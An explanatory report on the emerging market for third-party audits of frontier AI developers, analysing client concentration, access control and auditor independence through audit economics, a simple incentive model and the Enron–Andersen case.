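# Client concentration and mutual dependence in the market for frontier AI audits

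## Who buys, sells and controls audits of frontier AI

In a frontier AI audit, an outside body examines some of the most capable AI systems and the company that built them. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The auditor tests the models, reads internal documents where the developer permits it, and reports on whether the evidence supports the developer's statements about safety and security. Such reports are useful to governments, customers and insurers, who can seldom check the statements themselves because much of the evidence is confidential and takes specialist skill to understand.

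Auditing of frontier AI is new, and its terms are not yet settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for any work that measures a system or checks a claim about it. It reserves "audit" for a rigorous assessment in which outsiders use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Hardly any work so far meets that definition. Journalists and policymakers use "auditor", "evaluator" and "assessor" more or less interchangeably for anyone who examines a developer from outside.

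Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own. In-house testers know the system best, but their employer has a launch date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

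*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several developers, describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning key tests, reviewing the tests' design, or checking whether the results support the safety claims. They can also bring independent methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. Finally, they can supply scarce expertise and extra staff during busy periods of testing, a role closer to that of a contractor than an independent check. The Forum regards outside assessment as a complement to internal testing and leaves its timing and depth to the developer.

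The closest familiar comparison is the audit of company accounts, in which an outsider also reads confidential records to tell the public whether a company's statements can be believed. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to the financial statement, and the measures that keep a model safe to a company's internal controls. But the law requires listed companies to buy an audit, professional standards govern how auditors work, and in the United States a public board inspects the auditors. A listed company that denies its auditor access gets no clean opinion and fails in its filing duties, whereas a frontier developer that denies an evaluator access can usually still release its model on schedule. The parties to an AI audit also negotiate a new confidential contract each time, with no agreed threshold for a pass. The findings can quickly go out of date, since a developer may alter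 the model a week after the test.

### Access and who grants it

Anyone with an account can test a public product, but deeper testing needs the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues classify access by depth. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and internal activity. They use a separate category, outside-the-box access, for training data, source code, logs, company documents, and versions of the model without its usual refusals.

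In January 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access. Some could test a version before release, but seldom more than a few weeks ahead, and developers often cut that to days. Evaluators also faced rate limits that made testing very slow, models that changed during an evaluation, and software faults that appeared only after hours of running. A developer can narrow access in these ways without ever refusing it. The same problems can also arise unintentionally, so an auditor who suspects retaliation will struggle to tell whether the engineering team is just busy.

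Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that because developers hold the models, data and logs, they largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays, what the public may read and how to interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues add that an evaluator who hopes to see a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one.

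AI developers do not always have full control over audits of their systems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave non-public information to METR, a non-profit evaluator, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and none of them had a right to approve the text. The published report still left out some supporting context, and readers could not see where each omission was.

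### The buyers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the steady customers, and both have continuing relationships with private evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind also brings in outside assessors but usually does not name them, so it is unclear how thorough their work is or whether they may talk about it. Meta, Mistral and xAI have used outside assessors less consistently, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. An auditor who loses the goodwill of OpenAI or Anthropic therefore loses a good part of the existing market, though outsiders cannot calculate how much while the contracts stay confidential.

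These companies bought outside tests for years although no American law required them to. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose as providing additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Reputation, competition and the hope of winning cautious business customers also motivated them. A buyer with these motives would much prefer a favourable report, but it also needs one that people will believe, which gives the auditor some bargaining power.

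Governments have put only light pressure on developers to accept outside evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to undergo external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is optional, and Meta declined. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, though Newsday reported that developers' participation is voluntary.

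State legislatures have gone further, though slowly. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. California followed in September with a scheme for designating qualified verifiers, but it does not require developers to use one. Connecticut set up a pilot for up to five verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require an assessment every six months. Kalkar and colleagues, who collected these measures, observe that independent evaluation for now depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

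### The sellers

A few specialised non-profits, some commercial firms and two prominent government institutes audit frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated the staff numbers below in early 2026.

| Auditor | Legal form and size | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit, about 21–50 staff | Model capabilities; reviews of developers' own risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Non-profit at the time of the estimate, about 15–20 staff | Deceptive behaviour in models |
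| Transluce | Non-profit | Tests that look inside models |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological risks |
| Goodfire | Start-up company | Tools for reading a model's internal workings |
| Accenture, Booz Allen | Large commercial contractors | Evaluation among many other services |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body, over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
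| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government body with a substantially smaller budget | Testing before release |

Smaller specialists such as Irregular, Gray Swan and FAR.AI test for particular weaknesses, mostly in security. Brundage and colleagues estimated the dedicated workforce of the non-profits and government institutes at a few hundred full-time people. They thought the field could probably cover every frontier developer at a low level of assurance by recruiting from neighbouring professions. It could not meet demand at the highest level, and the techniques for that level do not exist yet.

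Philanthropists and developers both fund private evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few evaluators appear across developers' system cards, that some of them receive money from companies they help to evaluate, and that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the field. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it still depends on them for access.

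*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the leading companies. One lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, said that he was appointed after the work had ended. Such personal ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people, and they create an opportunity for firms from outside it. A large consultancy has many other clients, so it should depend less on the audit fee from one developer, but its staff may not be able to examine a frontier model as well as METR's can.

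### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors working inside the company. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI made a similar commitment the same month, and Anthropic soon brought in Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

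Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that under the proposal Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, still expected redaction to become a political and commercial question. The exception for proprietary information looks like the weak point, because nearly everything an auditor sees inside a developer is proprietary in some sense.

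Edwards and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, also doubted that people who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff would stay critical of it. Yet Chiodo holds that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. Interviews and daily contact make an audit better informed, but they also create the friendships that worry Chiodo.

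The idea of outside audit reached the White House less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83*.

The two-page text, which Mascellino (2026) summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

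- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls operate and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and from the auditor.

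The external auditor's task is narrower than Amodei's, because the auditor assesses controls that the company itself has designed and reports to the company's board. The Accord gives no outsider the power to enforce any of this and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that this force, the administration's task force on the subject, has no statutory authority.

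The Accord set no dates at first. In early December the signatories, with xAI now listed as SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that the controls must meet, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The commitment to "hire" also lets each company choose its auditor and agree the terms. Six large companies now have a few weeks to find auditors, who were already in short supply.

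### Whether companies act on outside findings

All this assumes that outside findings change what developers do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors at the Belfer Center, a research centre of Harvard's Kennedy School, looked for public evidence of such changes in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had issued between March 2023 and August 2026, and drew 1,120 distinct findings from them. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own published safety frameworks.

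Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

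The measure is strict, so the 86% counted as inaction includes companies that fixed a fault without saying so, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American institutes found faults before release and developers repaired them. The Belfer sample also includes academic work, much of which may have reached the developer only as a published paper, so the figure doesn't directly estimate how companies treat auditors they have invited in. It does show that developers can leave serious published findings without a public answer, and usually do. An auditor deciding whether to risk the relationship by reporting such a finding can't count on the report having much visible effect.

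### Four features of the market

That choice is harder in this market than in most, for four reasons. First, there are few clients, so a single developer can account for much of an auditor's future income and research, a share that accounting scholars call client importance. Second, clients control access, so a developer can punish an unwelcome report by narrowing the next engagement, even if it pays no fee. Third, qualified auditors are scarce, but this gives them little protection while developers can go without an audit or settle for a less expert auditor. Only a developer that needs a credible report would find it hard to replace METR. Fourth, auditors face no liability designed for this work. Under the Accord, an auditor who passes faulty controls owes nothing to the people the model later harms.

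## When an auditor with few clients reports a serious problem

An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it and risk losing the client, or keep quiet and risk exposure later. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Discovery depends mostly on skill and access, while reporting depends on what the auditor stands to lose, which is the focus of DeAngelo's main argument.

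### What one client is worth

The argument starts from the cost of getting to know a client, as Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Suppose the first audit of a company costs an audit firm $1.5 million, because its staff must learn how the company's systems work, and the second costs $1 million. A rival taking over in the second year would still have to spend $1.5 million, so the existing auditor can charge nearly that much and earn about $500,000 above its costs. The firms bidding for the first audit can foresee this profit and compete for it by cutting their opening price to about $1 million, which is $500,000 below cost, a practice accountants call low-balling.

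The auditor only breaks even over the two years. But by the second year it has already made its loss, and it can recover the money only by keeping the client. The $500,000 is a quasi-rent, the amount an auditor earns by keeping an existing client beyond what it would earn without that client. The client can threaten to take the quasi-rent away by leaving, which gives it some power over the auditor's report, even in a market with many competing auditors.

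DeAngelo argued that the auditor's other clients offset this power. If an auditor conceals a fault for one client and the truth comes out, its other clients may leave. Their quasi-rents therefore act as what she called a "collateral bond", a deposit that the auditor forfeits for dishonesty. She concluded that a large firm with many clients should be more independent than a small one. This reasoning leads to a measure called client importance, which Susanto and Herusetya's *The Impact of Client Importance on Earnings Management and Going-Concern Opinion* defines as the quasi-rents from one client divided by all the quasi-rents the auditor receives. It is 10% for an auditor with ten equal clients and 25% for one with four.

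*An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997) makes the same argument using revenue, because nobody had data on quasi-rents. An auditor's only client can pressure it by threatening to take its revenue away, but an auditor with many clients risks its income from all of them if it gives in to one. The six largest accounting firms then earned more than $6 billion a year from American audits, so they had a lot of income to lose. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose members had an interest in the conclusion, paid for the study, but the logic doesn't depend on that.

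Simunic and Stein criticized DeAngelo's argument as mechanistic, because everything in it follows from an assumed learning curve and competitive bidding, and in 1986 nobody had shown that auditing had a significant learning curve. A 1988 study by Levinthal and Fichman, which Antle and colleagues cite, later gave some indirect support. It found that the chance of an auditor and client parting rose during the first four years and then fell, as one would expect if a long relationship gradually becomes more valuable to both. That pattern could reflect learning, trust, or the early departure of badly matched pairs. For frontier AI, the source of the quasi-rent matters less than its size, and keeping a client also gives an auditor continued access to the model, an incentive that accountants seldom have.

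### Specific investments and hold-up

*Transaction Cost Economics*, the economist Oliver Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), explains how a competitive market can turn into a relationship between two parties who need each other. Many suppliers may compete for a contract at the start, but the winner then invests in equipment or knowledge that would be worth less to anyone else. When the contract comes up for renewal, both the buyer and the supplier have few good alternatives. Williamson called this bilateral dependency. Some of it can arise without planning, as staff learn on the job.

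*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press. A publisher leases the press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs, including $1,500 to run it. Moved elsewhere, the press would bring in only $1,000 a day. Its quasi-rent is $3,000, the lease payment minus the running costs and the value elsewhere. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can claim that business is bad and demand a lower price, which economists call hold-up. If a second local publisher would pay $3,500, the first can force the price down by almost $2,000 a day before the owner does better by switching. Without the second publisher, the owner could lose the whole $3,000.

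The press owner can also threaten the publisher. A newspaper can't wait a week for another press, so the owner might allege breakdowns and ask for more money. A party that can wait or do without is much harder to hold up. Book publishers, for example, plan further ahead and can use presses almost anywhere, which Klein and colleagues suggest is one reason why newspapers usually own their presses and book publishers usually don't.

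A frontier auditor invests in its relationship with a developer when its staff learn the developer's internal tools, build tests around its models and get to know the people who can explain them. The developer invests too, by briefing the auditor's staff and trusting them with confidential information, and it would have to do this again with a new auditor. The two sides differ mainly in what they lose if the relationship ends. The auditor loses access to the model it was examining, which another developer's model can't replace, even if working on that model can keep its staff in practice. The developer loses an outside opinion on its safety claims, which may be valuable at some times and only inconvenient at others.

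Apart from any fee, access gives an evaluator material for research, helps it recruit people who want to study the newest models, and gives donors a reason to fund it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Hold-up in this market may therefore take the form of narrower access, which is as hard to prove as the press owner's fake breakdowns.

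Where hold-up is a serious danger, Klein and colleagues expect one party to buy the other, as when newspapers own their presses. Buying the auditor wouldn't work here, because it would become just another internal tester. The alternatives are a contract that a court can enforce and the developer's fear of losing future business. Contracts can't cover every dispute about access, and litigation is slow. Fear of losing business restrains a developer only if other auditors would refuse to work with it, and so far developers have had little reason to expect that.

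The possibility of hold-up can make audits worse even without an open dispute. Klein and colleagues expect firms to invest less in a partner who could exploit the investment. An evaluator might therefore prefer tests that it can run on any developer's model, even if they examine each model in less depth. Williamson observes that most people do what they say most of the time, and most AI evaluations presumably go smoothly too. Trouble comes with unusual, high-stakes events, such as a finding that could delay a launch.

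### A simple model of the choice

The following model, this reference's own illustration with invented numbers, combines DeAngelo's argument with the value of access. An auditor has N equal clients and has found a serious fault at one of them. It reports the fault if the expected cost of reporting is no greater than the expected cost of silence:

p(F + A) + s(N − 1)F ≤ d[r(N − 1)F + L]

The letters have these meanings:

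- F is the value of one client's future fees, counting only the quasi-rent.
- A is the value of that client's access.
- p is the chance that reporting loses the client.
- s is the share of each other client's fees that the auditor loses by seeming strict.
- d is the chance that silence later comes to light.
- r is the share of the other clients' fees that the auditor then loses.
- L is what the auditor must then pay in liability.

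The left side is what the auditor loses by being honest, and the right side is what it loses by getting caught. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) makes a similar comparison for sellers in general: a seller keeps its promises when cheating would cost it more in future profits than it gains today. One assumption needs particular care: an exposed auditor loses fees from other clients but not access to their models. A developer may see little reason to shut out an auditor for keeping quiet about a competitor.

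In DeAngelo's case, only fees matter, so A, s and L are all zero. If p is 0.5, d is 0.1, r is 0.5, and F is set to 1 so that costs are in units of one client's fees, reporting has an expected cost of 0.5. Silence has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, for each of the other clients. The two costs are equal when the auditor has ten other clients, or 11 in all, and reporting costs less than silence when it has more.

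With 11 equal clients, each supplies about 9% of the auditor's fees. Accounting rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of annual fees. The model's figure is close to these limits only by coincidence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could stay under such limits, since there are so few frontier developers, and suggest that a higher one may be needed. An auditor that divided its work equally among the six companies in the White House Accord would receive almost 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits.

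An auditor with four clients has only three others to lose, so its expected cost of silence is 0.15, far below the 0.5 it risks by reporting. Liability could make up the difference, but L would have to be at least 3.5 times the value of one client's future fees, because the auditor expects to pay it only one time in ten. Frontier AI auditors don't face the substantial liability that company auditors do. Antle and colleagues report that in 1993 the six largest accounting firms spent $1.08 billion, before insurance, on judgments, settlements and legal defence, which was 19.4% of their accounting and audit revenue.

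The risk of losing access makes the problem worse. If access is worth as much as the fees, so that A is 1, reporting has an expected cost of 1 while the cost of silence stays the same. The auditor then needs 21 clients, or liability of 8.5 if it has four. These figures assume that other developers would not withdraw access from an auditor exposed for staying silent. If they did, A would add to the cost of silence as well as the cost of reporting, and the threshold would return to 11 clients. An agreement among developers to exclude dishonest auditors would therefore do some good, though the same developers could just as easily exclude strict ones.

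Now suppose that strictness puts off other clients, with A back at zero. If reporting a fault loses the auditor 2% of each other client's fees, it needs 18 clients instead of 11 for reporting to cost less than silence. At 5%, no number of clients is enough, because each additional client adds equally to the cost of reporting and the cost of silence. Above 5%, each additional client strengthens the incentive to stay silent. DeAngelo's bond works only if the other clients object more to a dishonest auditor than to a strict one. In Sivan Frenkel's economic model of credit rating agencies, the agencies have two reputations, one with the companies they rate and one with investors.

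Nobody has measured s for AI auditors. It could well be large, since there are few developers and each soon learns how an auditor behaved at the others. But it could be negative if some developers want a strict auditor whose approval will impress their customers. If each of them paid 5% more after a tough report, six clients would be enough.

Higher fees don't help much by themselves. In the basic case F is on both sides and cancels out, so doubling every client's fees leaves the threshold at 11. Higher fees help somewhat where access is valuable, because the auditor has more to lose from exposure relative to the access it hopes to keep. With A at 1, doubling F reduces the number of clients needed from 21 to 16. An auditor that takes no fees can't be threatened with lost revenue, but F is then zero and only liability remains on the right side. Any developer with valuable access could silence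 such an auditor if money and access were all it cared about. Something outside the model must keep it from staying silent, such as donors who would stop their grants after a scandal, or its staff's own reasons for doing the work.

### Few auditors as well as few clients

A shortage of qualified auditors makes it less risky for an auditor to report a serious problem, but also less risky to cover one up. A developer that needs an audit and can't find another auditor is less likely to dismiss the one it has, so p falls. The auditor's other clients would also struggle to replace it if it had covered up a fault, so r falls too. If the shortage halves both, the threshold stays at 11 clients.

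Liability becomes more effective in that case, because scarcity doesn't reduce what a court can award. The auditor with four clients now needs an L of only 1.75 instead of 3.5. But a reputation for strictness becomes more dangerous. With r at 0.25, losing 2.5% of each other client's fees is enough to make honesty unprofitable at any number of clients. Scarcity would probably lower s too, since clients who can't replace a dishonest auditor can't easily replace a strict one either, but it may not fall by as much.

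All this assumes that clients must have an audit, but most outside evaluation is still voluntary. A developer annoyed by a report can keep the auditor, find another, or go without. Scarcity makes it harder to find another auditor, but it doesn't stop the developer from going without one. The developer is then like the book publisher who can wait for a press, and p may stay near 0.5 however few auditors there are.

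The value of r then depends on why the other developers buy audits. Those who want a report that customers will believe gain nothing from a discredited auditor and can go without an audit, so r stays high. Those who want any report at all, perhaps to meet a public commitment, may keep the auditor because there are few alternatives, so r falls. If p stays at 0.5 while r falls to 0.25, the threshold rises from 11 clients to 21. Voluntary audits under a promise like the White House Accord could come close to this worst case, because a developer can narrow the next audit or choose a less expert firm without breaking its promise, and a lenient auditor still helps it keep that promise.

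A legal duty to have an audit would change p, provided that the law also required the auditor to be qualified. If qualified auditors are still scarce when the Illinois requirement takes effect in 2028, they may be in a stronger position than ever before, unless the state accepts almost any consultancy as qualified.

Scarcity may also protect honesty by keeping fees high. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models a market with two groups of auditors, one of which already has a reputation for honesty that the other can't acquire. If a client later fails, an investigation reveals whether its auditor lied, and a liar must leave the industry. The smallest bribe a reputable auditor would accept equals the chance of getting caught multiplied by the value of all its future fees. If the client has a 30% chance of failing, and the auditor values each year's fee at 90% of the year before,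 the bribe must be at least 2.7 times the annual fee.

In McLennan and Park's model, reputable auditors earn high fees only while they are few. As their share of the market grows, competition eventually lowers the fees, and smaller bribes become tempting. Beyond a certain share, the system breaks down because no auditor has enough to lose. McLennan and Park contrast this with DeAngelo's work, in which reputation needed no barrier to entry. The result also complicates the case for the large and diverse pool of frontier AI auditors that Brundage and colleagues want.

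The two positions address different problems. In McLennan and Park's model, a client and its auditor never deal with each other again after the audit, so the client can tempt the auditor with a bribe but can't threaten to take away future work. Frontier auditors currently face the problem DeAngelo described, and with only a few hundred specialists in the field, competition between too many honest auditors is a distant danger. Still, McLennan and Park's result is a reason to be cautious about how the field grows, because new entrants who compete mainly on price could leave careful auditors with less to lose by being dishonest.

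### Which term each counterweight changes

A counterweight is any arrangement that makes an auditor better off reporting honestly than staying silent. In the table's base case, an auditor has four clients, and the access they provide is worth as much to it as their fees. Its expected loss is 1 if it reports and 0.15 if it stays silent. Each row changes only one thing from this base case.

| Counterweight | Term it changes | Result for this auditor |
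|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the auditor | Takes F and s off the left side | Cost of reporting falls to 0.5 |
| Legal right of access | Takes A off the left side | Cost of reporting falls to 0.5 |
| Legal duty to have a qualified audit | Lowers p while auditors are scarce | p must fall from 0.5 to 0.075 |
| Minimum terms that all evaluators demand | Lower p and perhaps s | p must fall from 0.5 to 0.075 |
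| Inspections, second audits, protection for whistle-blowers | Raise d | d must rise from 0.1 to 0.67 |
| A licence that a dishonest auditor loses | Raises r, to 1 at most | Cost of silence rises to 0.3 |
| Auditor liability | Raises L | L must reach 8.5 |
| More clients | Raises N | 21 clients needed |

Pooled funding isn't in the table because its effect depends on who chooses the auditor. If a common fund pays for audits but each developer still picks the firm, a strict auditor still loses the work and the money. For the same reason, fees that don't depend on the result are necessary but not sufficient, as Brundage and colleagues point out. If auditors are assigned, a common fund stops developers from punishing them by haggling or paying late.

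Assignment and a legal right of access each remove half of what the auditor stands to lose by reporting, and neither is enough alone. Together they remove all of it in principle, because the developer has nothing left to withhold. In practice a developer would still find ways to be unhelpful, so some risk of retaliation (p) would remain, but this auditor could tolerate a small risk without staying silent.

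The effects of remedies on the right side multiply. A licence alone raises the cost of silence to 0.3. Doubling the chance of exposure, to 0.2, also raises that cost to 0.3, and the two remedies together raise it to 0.6. If a legal right of access also reduces the cost of reporting to 0.5, an auditor with four clients will report even though the developers still choose and pay it. Liability also depends on the chance of exposure. If silence never comes to light, d is zero, and no award of damages will change the auditor's decision.

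The four features of the market are worse together than apart. An auditor with few clients has little reputation to lose, so liability would have to deter it from staying silent, and it faces none. The developer's control over access gives the auditor more to lose by reporting, with no matching penalty for silence. Scarcity protects the auditor from dismissal only where the developer must have an audit. Changing just one of these features may therefore achieve very little, and if one remedy disappoints when tried alone, that is weak evidence against using the remedies together.

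### What the model leaves out

The auditor in this model cares only about money and access. Antle and colleagues list other influences on real auditors, including professional pride, personal relationships and family circumstances. Many people who evaluate AI models took the job because they fear what the models could do, and some would publish a dangerous finding even if doing so closed their organisation. Others might stay silent out of friendship with the developer's staff or the hope of a job there. A non-profit may also persuade itself, perhaps correctly, that keeping access will do more good in the long run than one public quarrel.

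Moreover, individuals make the decisions, not whole firms. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined the five largest accounting firms' local offices, which sign contracts with clients and issue the reports. No client accounted for more than 0.2% of the sales audited by any of these firms, but on average a client accounted for about 8% of the sales audited by its local office. Studies of whether such dependence affects the reports start from this difference. Similarly, a consultancy may have thousands of clients while the partner who runs its frontier AI practice has two, and that partner's pay and prospects may depend on both. The consultancy's tax clients also may not care much about a failed AI audit, so counting them in N overstates the bond.

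Client size also matters. Reynolds and Francis point out that a big client brings more fees but also more risk, because a failed audit there attracts more attention and larger lawsuits. They estimate that a claim for a 10% fall in the market value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any big accounting firm. A missed fault at a leading AI developer would be just as conspicuous, so d and r could be higher there than at a minor one. Without liability, the auditor would still face bad publicity, though not lawsuits.

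In the model, the auditor is also certain about the fault, but real evaluators can misread a result or test the wrong version of an AI system. If the auditor thinks the problem has only an even chance of being real, the expected penalty for silence is halved, and in the basic case the auditor needs 21 clients instead of 11. A false alarm would also embarrass the auditor and give the developer a respectable reason to end the contract. Doubt may therefore keep an auditor quiet just as client pressure does, and an outsider can't easily tell which is responsible.

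An auditor rarely has to choose between fully reporting a finding and concealing it, because it can call the same weakness a critical failure, a limitation or an area for further work. Milder wording is less likely to offend the developer. It also lowers the risk of exposure, since the auditor can later point to the sentence in which it raised the issue. Saying nothing is riskier and more obviously dishonest. An auditor with four clients and a serious finding will probably write something about it, but the pressure to avoid offending the developer will affect how alarming it sounds.

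## Accounting firms and their largest clients

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was among its largest clients. Enron kept debts and losses out of its published accounts through deals with outside partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Andersen approved those accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and by the end of August 2002 Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies.

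### Enron's share of Andersen's income

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week, according to a U.S. Senate report on the conduct of Enron's board. About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, denied that money had made the firm less vigilant. According to CFO magazine, he said on television in January 2002 that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and Enron "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees".

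Andersen's Houston office carried out the Enron audit, and it depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. The accounting researcher Jere Francis calculated that Enron supplied less than 2% of Andersen's national revenue from listed clients but more than 35% of the Houston office's. *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality and Audit Pricing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2010) quotes this comparison to show why researchers should study offices as well as firms.

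The two percentages lead to opposite predictions. If an auditor's revenue from other clients gives it a reason to stay honest, as DeAngelo argued, a firm that earns 98% of its revenue elsewhere has little reason to risk that revenue for Enron. But an office that would lose a third of its revenue has a strong reason to keep Enron happy. The office also collects most of the benefit from keeping a client, while the whole firm bears the losses from a scandal. Reynolds and Francis call this a moral hazard and note that the big firms try to limit it by screening out risky clients and sharing profits between offices.

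Andersen's leaders knew that Enron was risky. They discussed dropping it in February 2001, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. They kept the client after estimating that its fees could reach $100 million a year and that they could manage the risks, Fox News (2015) reported. The following month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work, so Enron got rid of a critic without dismissing the firm. A frontier developer could similarly ask for different evaluators on the next engagement, and nobody outside would hear of it.

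Fees may not fully explain Andersen's leniency towards Enron. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds* reports that Andersen's staff had their own floor in Enron's headquarters, carried Enron identity cards and wore Enron golf shirts. Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnership deals that it then audited, so auditors who criticised those deals would have been criticising their colleagues' work. The auditors had reasons of friendship, pride and money to be lenient, and we can't tell from one case how much each mattered.

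In May 2000, Andersen told the audit committee of Enron's board, the directors who work with the auditor, that transactions with related parties were a high priority because of their risks. But it didn't tell the committee that the controls on those transactions were failing, according to an investigation for the board reproduced in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002).

### Tests on thousands of clients

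Researchers can't watch an auditor give in to a client, so they look for signs of it in published accounts. One sign is a shortage of going-concern opinions, in which the auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Another is large abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and its cash flow, and abnormal accruals are the part that its sales growth and equipment don't explain. Managers can use them to adjust profits, so if auditors are lenient with important clients, those clients should have larger abnormal accruals.

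Reynolds and Francis studied 6,747 American companies that the largest accounting firms audited in 1996, and estimated how important each was to its auditor's local office. Of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received a going-concern opinion. More important clients were somewhat more likely to receive one, though the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). In a sample of 4,952 companies, more important clients also had smaller abnormal accruals, and the statistical evidence for this was much stronger. Both results suggest that auditors were stricter with important clients.

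However, Reynolds and Francis measured a client's importance by its share of office fees, which they estimated from the logarithm of its sales. This greatly compresses the differences between companies. The largest company in the accruals sample had sales of about $164 billion, but it counts as only 1.6 times as important as a company with sales of $141 million. A client therefore scores highly mainly when its office has few other clients. The study is good evidence about small offices, but a client as large as Enron would hardly have stood out in it.

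Chung and Kallapur (2003) avoided this problem by using actual fees from 2000, the year Enron paid its $52 million. They measured the importance of each of 1,871 clients by dividing its fees by the audit firm's American revenue, or by an estimate of the local office's revenue. They found no statistically significant link between a client's importance and its abnormal accruals, even among companies with weaker governance or more opportunity to manipulate profits.

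These results are evidence against the idea that auditors are routinely lenient with important clients. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures, since one case like Enron among 1,871 companies would barely change the average. They also come from a market in which a typical client matters less to its auditor than a frontier developer would to an AI auditor.

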